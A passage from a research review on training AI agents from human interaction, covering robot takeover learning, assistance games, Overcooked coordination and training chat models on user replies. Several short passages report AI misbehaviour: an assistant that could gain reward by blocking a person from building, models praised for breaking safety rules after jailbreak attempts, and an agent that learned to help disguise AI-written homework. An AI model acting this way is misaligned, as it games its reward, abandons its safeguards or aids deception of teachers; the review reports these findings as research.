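People are also inconsistent about timing. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings, and 13% of one operator's marks differed by more than 3.3 seconds. Operators may well be more consistent when supervising a live robot, but penalizing a single step will still often penalize the wrong one. GAINS estimates the whole range of outcomes an action might have, instead of the average, and prefers actions whose bad outcomes are mildest. Its success rate was 22% higher than RLIF's.

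Another remedy is to help people step in sooner. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) presents an algorithm that shows the supervisor the agent's predicted path. The driver in the example might then see the collision coming at 30 metres. The algorithm also applies each correction to the next few positions on that path, so one takeover covers more of the road.

#### Over-cautious takeovers

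An over-cautious supervisor penalises behaviour that would have worked. In the Q-OIL data, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the person, and 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. Corrections were also less efficient than planned demonstrations, implying about 3.2 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations. Some of this may be a difference in style, since a person who grasps an object from the other side can look wrong when judged against a single trained policy. *ROVE* (2026) also treats takeovers of humanoid robots as data of mixed quality, partly because people need time to adapt to the robot after taking over.

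#### Habitual takeovers

If an operator always finishes the difficult part, the robot gets credit for successes it did not achieve itself. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn HIL-SERL operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because the program then overestimates the value of the situations leading up to the takeovers, and training can become unstable. The positive values for driving towards the parked car arise in much the same way.

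Q-OIL is designed to avoid this. It gives a small bonus for steps under human control, which draws the robot towards what people do, but it keeps two estimates of value. One includes the bonus and guides the robot. The other includes only the task reward and is always the one used to value later situations, so the bonus cannot spread to the mistakes that came before the takeover. The bonus fades as takeovers become rare.

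Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL did best and HG-DAgger made some progress, while RLIF and the HIL-SERL method failed to learn within 8,000 to 12,000 steps. The rankings had been different with simulated supervisors, where the HIL-SERL method did better when takeovers came at random and HG-DAgger did better when they followed bad actions. Most of the evidence for RLIF comes from simulated supervisors who react to bad actions, so RLIF probably works less well with people than that evidence suggests, although it did learn from a human in the peg task.

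### The strain of watching

Silence can mean approval only if someone is paying attention. Peng and colleagues assume an attentive supervisor and show that the share of steps on which the person and agent together do something unwanted is at most

κ + εψ,

where κ is the share of steps with a mistake that the person lets pass, ε is the person's own error rate and ψ is the share of steps the person drives. If κ and ε are both 2% and ψ is 37%, the limit is about 2.7%. As the agent improves and ψ falls, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from lapses in attention.

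Supervisors' sessions lasted no more than an hour, followed by at least three hours of rest. They found jittery agents especially tiring, so the agent, like Deep COACH, always takes its top choice. When Peng and colleagues made its choices partly random in CARLA, the person had to drive almost twice as many steps, and the success rate dropped from 73% to 20%. Supervisors said they could not react in time when the car suddenly swerved.

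A program can also do some of the intervening. In *UniIntervene* (2026), this reduced human interventions by 57% compared with HIL-SERL, with slightly better results on five robot tasks. It may save less of the operator's attention, because an operator who steps in less often may still have to watch the whole time.

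## Learning from a human teammate's play, and whether people are needed in training

An agent can learn about a human teammate's goals, habits and expectations from their moves. The teammate is just playing the game, not judging the agent as a person does when they take over the controls because they've decided something is wrong. In Overcooked, a video game about running a busy kitchen, a cook who picks up a plate while the soup is boiling probably means to serve it, which is a goal. Always walking round the counter clockwise is a habit. A cook who puts an onion down within the agent's reach probably expects the agent to drop it in the pot.

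An agent can work out what a human teammate wants from how that person plays during a game. Designers can also train the agent beforehand on recordings of people playing. Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs these recordings, since it can also practise with other programs.

### Assistance games

An assistance game is a formal model of helping someone whose goal is hidden. The person and the agent act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_person, a_agent; θ), where θ is the goal, which only the person knows. The agent bases each action on everything that has happened so far and tries to maximise the discounted sum of the shared reward. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to papers from 2014 and 2016, one of which called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

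Suppose a player is building either a tower one block wide or a wall one block high, and the agent thinks both equally likely. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1 point, so placing a block now is worth nothing on average. The player then puts a second block on top of the first. If players put a block in the right place 90% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

P(tower | on top) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

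Adding a third block on top is now worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, so the agent was right to wait.

The agent can learn from corrections with the same rule it uses for the player's other actions. Suppose the agent adds that third block and the player removes it. If players do this half the time when they want a wall and 2% of the time when they want a tower, the probability that the player wants a tower drops from 90% to about 26%.

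The result depends on the human model, which is the set of figures for how people behave. If the player were clumsy and right only 60% of the time, the second block would have raised the probability of a tower to 60%. An agent that assumes people never make mistakes would have been certain after one block, and a single misplaced block would have misled it completely.

Laidlaw and colleagues see two advantages over training on human ratings. The agent's score depends on the person's real goal, so the agent gains nothing by tricking the person into approving, and it has a reason to wait or ask when unsure. Both advantages depend on the goals and human model used in training resembling real users' goals and behavior.

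### An assistant that builds houses

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Most assistance games solved in earlier work had about ten or fewer. Theirs is set in a version of Minecraft, where a player sees the blueprint of a house but the assistant does not. The space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are ten block types, counting air.

PPO, the algorithm that trained GPT-3 on contractors' rankings, produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost it points, so it stopped building before it had learned to guess the goal. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by keeping the person from building.

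AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing itself and searching ahead. A neural network reads the history of the game and makes four predictions: which actions look promising, how well the game will go from here, which block belongs in each position, and what the person will do next. The search then repeats these steps many times before each move:

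1. It tries an assistant action, favouring those that look promising or have done well in earlier tries.
2. It draws the person's next action from the network's prediction.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals, R̂ = Σ p(θ | history) R(s, a_person, a_agent; θ).
4. It continues until it reaches a position it has not examined, and uses the network's estimate of how the game will go from there.

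After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to better predict the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the true blueprint and the person's moves.

In tests with a simulated player, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the player's block actions from 200 to 158. The best PPO assistant built 7%. A version of AssistanceZero without memory built nothing useful, so the help depends on what the player has done earlier in the game.

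#### Which human model to train with

A program took the person's place in all this training. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight such programs, four of which appear below. The prediction error measures how badly each program predicts the moves of real people building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, rewarded for building | 12.23 | 99% |
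| AlphaZero, rewarded for building | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

Programs that only pursue the reward build far too fast and predict people badly, while programs that only imitate people accumulate small errors and build too slowly. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the purely reward-driven models produced the worst. The human data came from only 18 sessions with five people.

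#### The test with real players

Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human, in varying order. Players needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero removed the remaining wrong blocks after they broke one or two.

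The imitation-trained assistant was a weak baseline because it had only nine sessions of a human assistant to copy, besides simulated building. The players also worked from a fixed blueprint, whereas someone designing their own house may change their mind halfway.

By the loop test from the beginning of this report, AssistanceZero does not learn from its users. It works out what a player is building, but its network stays the same, and it starts the next game with the same assumptions about people.

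### The Playhouse agents

DeepMind's Playhouse project used people's reactions to train its agent. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), two players interact in a simulated house. One, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions. The other, the solver, is always the agent, which carries out the instructions or answers the questions.

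The agent first learned by imitating solvers in games between two people. People then played setter to the agent in five-minute sessions. In some sessions, a second person watched and took over when the agent failed. Afterwards, raters reviewed recordings from the solver's viewpoint and marked moments of progress or error. If the setter had asked for the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck was progress and wandering into another room was an error. The raters made about 5.1 million marks on 365,000 sessions.

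Two free-form sessions are usually too different to compare, so the reward model compares moments within one session. It assigns a utility U to everything that has happened up to a given time. For two moments t₁ and t₂, with only positive marks between them, training minimises

−log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)),

which pushes the later utility up. With only negative marks the two utilities swap places, and with no marks training keeps them close together. Pairs with both kinds of mark between them are left out.

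The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, U(t + 1) − U(t). This largely removes the positive circuits that trap agents trained on praise. If the agent picks up the duck and then drops it, the gain and loss roughly cancel, as long as the model has learned to treat the drop as an error.

No live person took part in the reinforcement learning, because existing algorithms needed too much data and were too unstable. The program recreated the start of a recorded session and replayed the setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely, so the replayed setter couldn't answer a question or respond to a new mistake. The agent also kept imitating human solvers during this training.

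In the final test, people gave the agent live instructions and judged the results. It succeeded 89% of the time, which Abramson and colleagues report as 92% of the human level in one part of the paper and 93% in another. It was faster and more successful than the agent trained by imitation alone.

Abramson and colleagues trained another agent on exact programmed rewards, rather than human judgements, for six tasks such as lifting an object or counting. It did well on those tasks but poorly on 162 difficult scenarios taken from sessions with people, presumably because real requests are much more varied.

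#### Interaction and labelling in the Playhouse

| Stage | What people did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Played in pairs | Interaction, but with each other |
| Play with the agent | Gave instructions and sometimes took over | Interaction, often on assigned topics |
| Marking | Judged recordings | Labelling |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | Replayed interaction, scored by the reward model |
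| Final test | Gave instructions and judged the results | Both |

The live play was partly artificial because setters often worked from prompts such as "Ask the other player to hand you something", sometimes with added rules such as avoiding the word "bed". They usually didn't need the things they asked for. The reward model learned from the raters' marks rather than the setters' own judgments.

The main experiment went through these stages once, but Abramson and colleagues repeated them for a single task, building towers. They collected 55,000 sessions with the imitation-trained agent, trained a new agent, and collected another 66,000 sessions with that one. Each round produced a better agent, and the agent from the second round scored higher than people did. A reward model is reliable only for behaviour close to what raters have seen, so raters need to judge the agent again when its behaviour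 changes.

### Why Go needs no human partner

Programs have learned to play Go better than any human by playing only against themselves. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games have a strategy that guarantees a certain result against any opponent, even one who plays unexpectedly, and self-play is a way of approaching that strategy.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small examples to show why this fails when the players share a reward. In the competitive example, the agent chooses the move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because its opponent blunders. In the cooperative example, the agent chooses the move that leads to 8 points if its partner plays well, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst possible result.

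Cooperation can fail even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two cooks share a ring-shaped corridor and score 1 if they walk in the same direction and 0 if they collide. Two copies of an agent that has learned to walk clockwise always score 1. The agent averages only 0.5 with people who are equally likely to walk in either direction and don't yield. More self-play doesn't help, because the copies already get a perfect score with each other.

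The agent could do better by knowing in advance which way people tend to walk, or by watching its partner's first step and following. Carroll and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that knowing about people in advance helps. Their critics argue that an agent can learn to follow a partner without ever encountering a person.

### The case for human data

Carroll and colleagues simplified Overcooked for research. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and serve it for 20 points. The game has five kitchens. Some are so cramped that the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in one, neither cook can make soup alone. For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people, trained an imitation model on half of them, and trained an agent to play well with that model. They trained a second imitation model on the other half and used it as the agent's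 test partner.

Agents trained by self-play or in a small population of programs did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the test partner. The agent that had practised with the human model did far better with that partner than either. Its advantage was smaller with sixty real players. It scored higher than the best rival in three kitchens and about the same in the other two. In some cases it also did better with a person than two people did together.

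In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for a person who was filling the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and often adapted to the person's choice of route. Real players partly compensated for the self-play agents' inflexibility by learning to work round it, which probably explains the weaker result.

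The argument for human data is strong because even a crude human model helped. The Minecraft experiment also supports it, since the human models built without human data produced the worst assistants. But Carroll and colleagues raised an objection to their own conclusion. The imitation model behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so it may have helped only by exposing the agent to more situations, and not because it resembles people. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that an agent trained on many different kitchens might not need human data.

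### The case for varied artificial partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argue that self-play fails because the agent meets only one kind of partner. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play from different random starting points, so some may learn to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. It keeps an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. A new agent then learns to play with all 96. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

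The weaker versions were essential. When paired with a model that imitated a person, agents trained with the full method delivered 10.6 soups a game, compared with 4.7 for agents trained only with experts. With an untrained partner, the two groups delivered 8.6 and 1.0 respectively.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with different agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served significantly more soup than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human model, and people preferred it to all the others. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

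This result seriously challenges the case for human data, because the agent trained without it played better with real people than the agent trained with a human model. The size of that advantage is less certain. The human model was built from half of only five recorded games per kitchen, fewer than Carroll and colleagues had used, and people's preference for the agent trained without human data was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). More or better human data might have reversed the result.

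*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares how real players and models trained to imitate them divide up the cooking and serving, and finds that the models miss part of the range of human behaviour. An agent trained with such a model therefore doesn't encounter the missing behaviour, and testing the agent against the same model won't reveal the problem.

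### Evidence since then

Most later work has looked for better ways to vary the partners. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), adds partners whose habits clash with those already in the pool. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with its agent than with an expert human, though this was only one kitchen and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). In 2026, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reported good results when 40 people played with an agent trained with a variety of partners that play below their best.

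As a compromise, GAMMA trains a network to generate new partners by blending the styles it has seen from programs, people or both (described in *CooT*, 2025). *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adds an opponent that searches the generator's range for partners the agent coordinates with poorly. Limiting the search to that range stops the opponent from inventing partners that simply sabotage the game. In *PopGen* (2026), a language model generates the partners. This requires no recordings of play, but the model has learned a great deal about people from their writing, so "without human data" doesn't describe the method very well.

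The most direct test of Carroll and colleagues' own objection came in November 2026. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) vary the partners and the kitchens together. They train a pool of agents by self-play in computer-generated kitchens, then train a new agent with that pool, again in many kitchens. The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without predicting its partner's move, so the training encourages it to pick up the partner's habits. Zhang and colleagues could tell from the new agent's internal state how skilled its partner was.

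Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. It scored highest, and people found it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the others had trained specifically for them. The fifth was a self-play agent trained in many kitchens, which Jha and colleagues had earlier used to show that varied surroundings alone help an agent play with people. So an agent can learn to follow people without practising with them. However, none of the six had learned from human play, so the study doesn't show whether human data would have improved the result.

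Scores can also hide which partner is adapting. In the Overcooked experiment in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people paired with an AI tended to take over serving the dishes and leave the onions to the agent, with no visible change in the team's score.

The Overcooked agents all had a great advantage because everyone knew what counted as success. Strouse and colleagues say that their method needs a known, fixed reward, and may produce poor partners if that reward doesn't match how people approach the task. Training with varied artificial partners can teach an agent to get out of someone's way, but not which house the person wants or whether "near me" means within arm's reach. To learn such things, AssistanceZero needed example houses and a model of human behaviour, and the Playhouse agents needed human judgements. The case for including people in training is therefore much stronger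 for learning goals and standards than for learning to coordinate.

### AI teammates in commercial games

The success of an AI teammate in a commercial game depends partly on whether people enjoy playing with it. Krafton, the South Korean publisher of the shooting game PUBG: Battlegrounds, tested an AI teammate called Ella with the public from 17 June to 1 July 2026. Players talked to her while moving, looting and planning. A small language model on the player's computer interprets speech and the state of the game, according to Krafton's announcement in 蕃新聞's *《絕地求生》開啟「PUBG Ally」AI 夥伴測試，迎來 CPC 共同遊玩新時代！* (2026). Krafton planned to refine the technology using players' feedback, but didn't explain how in the announcement. The feedback could be used to retrain the model or only to guide the developers, and only retraining would meet the loop test. Krafton's Hyunseung Kim was due to talk about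 "training and evaluation with real players" in November, according to the conference programme, AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026).

Seong Jun-sik, who leads Krafton's research on AI for games, told reporters in July that players dislike bots that play too well. The company learned this from players and would not have learned it from self-play. 곽 (2026) reports in *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"* that Krafton is therefore developing the teammate at a range of skill levels, from one that only fills an empty place to one that plays as well as a person.

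## Turning chat users' replies into training updates

A chat assistant has no clear measure of success like the served soups in Overcooked or the red marks on wrong picks in the tangram game. One person may ask for a poem, a bug fix and advice about a rash within the same hour, and often only that person knows whether an answer helped. Their next message is usually the only evidence, and it can be feedback, a new task or both. For example, someone who gets twenty themes for a summer camp and replies "give me 20 more make them creative" is asking for more themes and also suggesting that the first twenty weren't creative enough.

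Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of messages opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 27% retried a task with some feedback, 5% retried it without feedback, and 1% gave praise. Praise is rare partly because satisfied people tend to leave. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback make up 83% of user messages.

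These labels can be uncertain. In one message counted as feedback, a user who has been told what hoods signify in a fictional world asks how different social classes there see them. The user could just as well be asking out of interest. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and tested a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, against their labels. Only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback in the conversations.

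### Rewriting the answer that failed

Jin and colleagues call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. One version of it turns a complaint into a pair of answers:

1. The model summarises a user's past messages in up to five points about how that person likes to be answered. This summary is the persona.
2. When a user retries a task with feedback, the model rewrites its earlier answer accordingly, without mentioning the feedback.
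3. A reward model that also sees the persona scores both answers. The program discards the pair if the rewrite scores lower, and applies further filters to remove pairs that probably come from unclear requests.
4. Training makes the rewrite more probable relative to the original.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β [log (π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log (π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))]).

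Here y⁺ is the rewrite, y⁻ the original answer, π the model in training, π_ref a frozen copy of the starting model, and β a constant. This is the loss that trained the reward model for GPT-3, except that an answer's score is how much its log-probability has increased since training began. The probabilities depend on the persona and the conversation up to the request, but not on the complaint, so the model has to learn to give the better answer the first time.

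A second version covers requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 answers, the reward model scores them using the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. The user's reactions affect this version only through the persona.

Training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The rewriting version used old logs from 1,268 real users. Llama had regenerated the assistant's replies in those logs, so some of the users' complaints are about answers it never gave. For example, the user who wrote "i said 2000 + word" was complaining about ChatGPT's essay, and Llama's might have been long enough.

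For the main test, OpenAI's o3 model compared new answers with ChatGPT's original ones in held-out conversations from 100 users.

| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the user's reply | 46.3% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's reply | 52.0% |

Rewriting with the user's reply raised the win rate by 19.5 points, while rewriting without it raised the rate by 13.8, so the reply itself contributed less than a third of the gain. The filter mattered more, since guided rewrites improved the result by 23.4 points with the filter but only 2.5 without it. Ten people preferred the trained models to the original Llama in about 73% of comparisons, but they did not compare the trained models with the ones trained without replies.

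Jin and colleagues also tested reasoning, with simulated users. A program told the model the first wrong step in a maths solution, but not the right answer. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. They did not compare these rewrites with ones made without the hint.

### Scoring the same answer twice

A model that can rewrite an answer after a complaint must already have some idea of what was wrong with it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this ability without generating a new answer. Their method, self-distillation, has the model calculate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer twice. The second time, the prompt also contains the user's reply, labelled as a future message. The training signal for token yᵢ is

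Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)],

where x is the conversation so far, o the user's reply and y₍<ᵢ₎ the part of the answer before the token.

For example, a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that they wanted only YES or NO. If the comma's probability falls from 0.10 before the complaint to 0.02 after it, its signal is ln(0.02 / 0.10), or about −1.61, so training makes the comma less probable. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.60 to 0.90, its signal is ln(0.90 / 0.60), or about +0.41, so the same complaint makes "YES" more probable. The update multiplies each token's signal Aᵢ by ∇ log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎), as COACH does with a trainer's button press.

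This also removes the need to sort messages into feedback and new tasks. If the user receives a draft email and then asks for 27 × 4, the second set of probabilities should be almost the same as the first. In the examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues inspected, unrelated replies produced signals close to zero, occasionally slightly positive. However, the method depends on how the model interprets the reply. A mistaken complaint can lower the probability of a correct statement if the model treats the complaint as correct, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish benign users from manipulative ones.

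The main experiment used 14,000 logged conversations between real users and ChatGPT, from a subset of WildChat selected for feedback, so the models were again learning from complaints about another model's answers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved on all five benchmarks, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, but lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding prompts. Two versions of Olmo3-7B gained at most 1.8 points. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still improved slightly on instruction-following but became slightly worse at maths and coding.

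As a check, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT's logged answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains from self-distillation can't come from copying ChatGPT. The researchers did not compare self-distillation with other ways of using users' replies.

Adaptation to individual users was much faster, but the users were simulated. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked short, casual summaries, and also judged the results. After 50 interactions, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons. In another run, the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted to the change.

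### Verdicts and directions for agents that act

An assistant that edits files and runs programs gets error messages and test results as well as the user's replies. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that runs OpenClaw, a personal agent that works on the user's computer. After each action, a judge model extracts up to two signals from what happens next.

The verdict is the majority of several votes of +1, 0 or −1, much like the output of the feedback decoder in the tangram game. The direction is a short hint, which the judge writes only if the reply shows what should have been different. "Thanks, looks good" therefore yields only a verdict, while "You should have checked the file first" also yields a direction. The agent's model then re-scores its own output with the hint in the prompt, as in self-distillation, and training adds the losses from the two signals.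 All this runs on separate servers, so the user can keep working while the model trains.

A vague or mistaken hint can cause large changes in the probabilities and destabilise training. The program therefore picks, from several candidate hints, the one that least changes the model's list of most likely tokens. It also limits each change in log-probability to between −1 and 1, so the comma's −1.61 would count as −1. These safeguards favour small corrections, which may slow learning when an entire answer was wrong.

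A language model simulated all the users in the personal-agent experiment. It played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who gave the agent tasks based on school maths problems. The student wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted warm comments. The measure was the number of sessions before the agent's first response suited the user three times in a row. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

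| Method | Sessions, one model for all three users | Sessions, a separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and directions | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Verdicts only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directions only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memories, no training) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memories, no training) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Using both signals was clearly better than using either alone. But when each user had a separate model, training was no faster than storing notes about the user's preferences. Training had an advantage only when the three users shared a model, and their wishes happened to be compatible. Real users often want opposite things. In a sample of WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred expansive ones.

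The choice of hint also mattered. With a larger model, randomly selected hints took 16.1 sessions on average, compared with 12.5 for the chosen hints and 15.8 for verdicts alone. Badly chosen hints can therefore cancel the benefit of having directions. The method also does not check whether a user's wish is acceptable, so the agent learned to help the student disguise AI-written homework as readily as it learned to be kind in its comments.

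### The case that chat feedback is noise

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints improves training. They took requests that had led to a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, answer them again. In one condition it saw the original answer and the complaint. In the other it saw only the request. They then trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions written by people for testing, while WildBench uses longer and harder requests from real users. With conversations from WildChat, the scores were:

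| New answers used for training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.1 | 26.0 | 3.1 | −19.0 |
| To random requests | 6.2 | 28.7 | 6.0 | 56.2 |
| To requests that drew complaints, complaint hidden | 6.4 | 28.0 | 5.8 | 51.7 |
| To requests that drew complaints, complaint shown | 6.9 | 23.4 | 6.3 | 31.8 |

Showing the user's complaint improved results on the short questions but made them considerably worse on the long ones. On WildBench, even choosing requests that had gone wrong worked no better than choosing requests at random. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state their requirements clearly, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requirements less closely.

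In LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site where people compare chatbots, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from people who tried to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. An algorithm that reinforces every praised answer would reinforce this compliance too.

These results conflict less with those of Jin and colleagues than they seem to. Liu and colleagues trained on every rewrite, and Jin and colleagues also found that unfiltered rewrites were of little use. They also got better results from training on pairs than from imitating only the better answer. Both teams found that a new answer written without the complaint provides much of the benefit. The complaint probably adds even less when the rewriting model is much stronger than the one that failed, because it is less likely to repeat the mistake.

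### Do the judges miss the improvement?

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied directly to the noise finding in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that the feedback works but that the language models used as judges do not detect its effects.

The researchers planted errors in answers so that they would know for certain what was wrong. A program damaged answers to 500 difficult requests, each in four ways, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. In one case, an instruction to delete inactive users from a database became an instruction to delete all users. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with and without simulated feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the planted error 95.6% of the time with feedback and 86.3% without. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it 77.9% of the time with feedback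 and 42.7% without.

The team then looked only at cases where the answer written with feedback fixed the error and the other answer did not. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two without seeing the feedback. It chose the corrected answer in 80.9% of Qwen's cases but only 54.6% of Gemini Flash's. Errors that a capable model can't find without help are apparently also hard for a judge to see.

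On 1,000 pieces of feedback from real logs, showing the model the feedback raised the rate of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for Gemini Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. The judge preferred the answer that resolved the complaint in only 34% and 54% of the relevant cases, respectively. These figures are much weaker evidence because the automatic check for resolved complaints agreed well with human annotators on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the real logs (0.24). The check also favours the model that has seen the user's reply, because it counts an answer as successful if it does what the reply asked for.

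The planted errors show that feedback can contain information a model lacks and that a judge can miss its value. So filters like the one Jin and colleagues used may discard some of the most informative rewrites along with the bad ones. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training a model on them, so they haven't shown that a better judge would eliminate the losses on WildBench.

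They also found that only 47.9% of the real feedback contained something that should apply to everyone who makes the same request, which limits what a shared model can learn from replies. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that is a personal requirement, and the model shouldn't start giving everyone vegan recipes.

### Different updates for different parts of a reply

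A single reply can mix general corrections with personal wishes. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, published in August, split each reply into parts and sort them by their relation to the original request:

- A fix is something every fully correct answer would need, such as a right date or a length limit stated in the request.
- A refinement is compatible with the request but optional, such as an analogy from cooking.
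- Anything else, such as an unrelated request for a poem, leads to no update.

Fixes train one component, which learns what was wrong for everyone and changes the model's default behaviour through self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Refinements train a second component, which learns when an optional extra is likely to be welcome. It sees a request and the model's first answer, then either keeps the answer or suggests a change. Both components are small sets of extra weights added to the same frozen model.

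In 15,000 user replies from real chat logs, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as neither. If these proportions are roughly right, most of the material used in self-distillation on whole replies shouldn't change the model's default behavior.

On a benchmark with simulated feedback, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.2 to 55.9 with the full method, compared with 49.6 for self-distillation on whole replies and 47.8 for DPO. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because more than half of the improvement came from the second component, which gives the model another chance to revise its answer. With real logs, Ministral3-14B gained 3.8 points on instruction-following and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and stayed level on a knowledge test. On held-out requests from the same kind of log, it gained only 1.1 points.

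Li and colleagues offer a likely reason for the small gain. By their criteria, 97.0% of tasks with simulated users contained feedback that was relevant, specific and possible to act on, compared with 50.4% of tasks with real users. Results from simulated users, including those for OpenClaw, are therefore probably too optimistic. The second component also had to learn when not to make a change. When Li and colleagues trained it only on cases that needed one, Ministral's instruction-following score fell from 69.7 to 57.6.

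### Preferences stored outside the model

If much feedback is personal, it may be better to leave the shared model unchanged. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, November 2026) proposed storing a user's preferences as a direction in the model's internal activity. A model represents its answer as a long list of numbers at each layer. The program subtracts the numbers for the first answer in a conversation from those for the answer after the user's feedback. It then averages these differences over many conversations, which is meant to cancel out the subject matter and leave the user's usual wishes. Whenever the model answers that user, the program adds a small multiple of this average to the model's numbers.

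The 40 test users were simulated from public LinkedIn profiles. After each had 60 conversations, another language model used the user's profile to judge answers on ten new topics. With the best settings, Qwen3-8B's rating rose from 1364 to 1605 on the Elo scale used in chess, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. Reversing a user's direction made the answers clearly worse.

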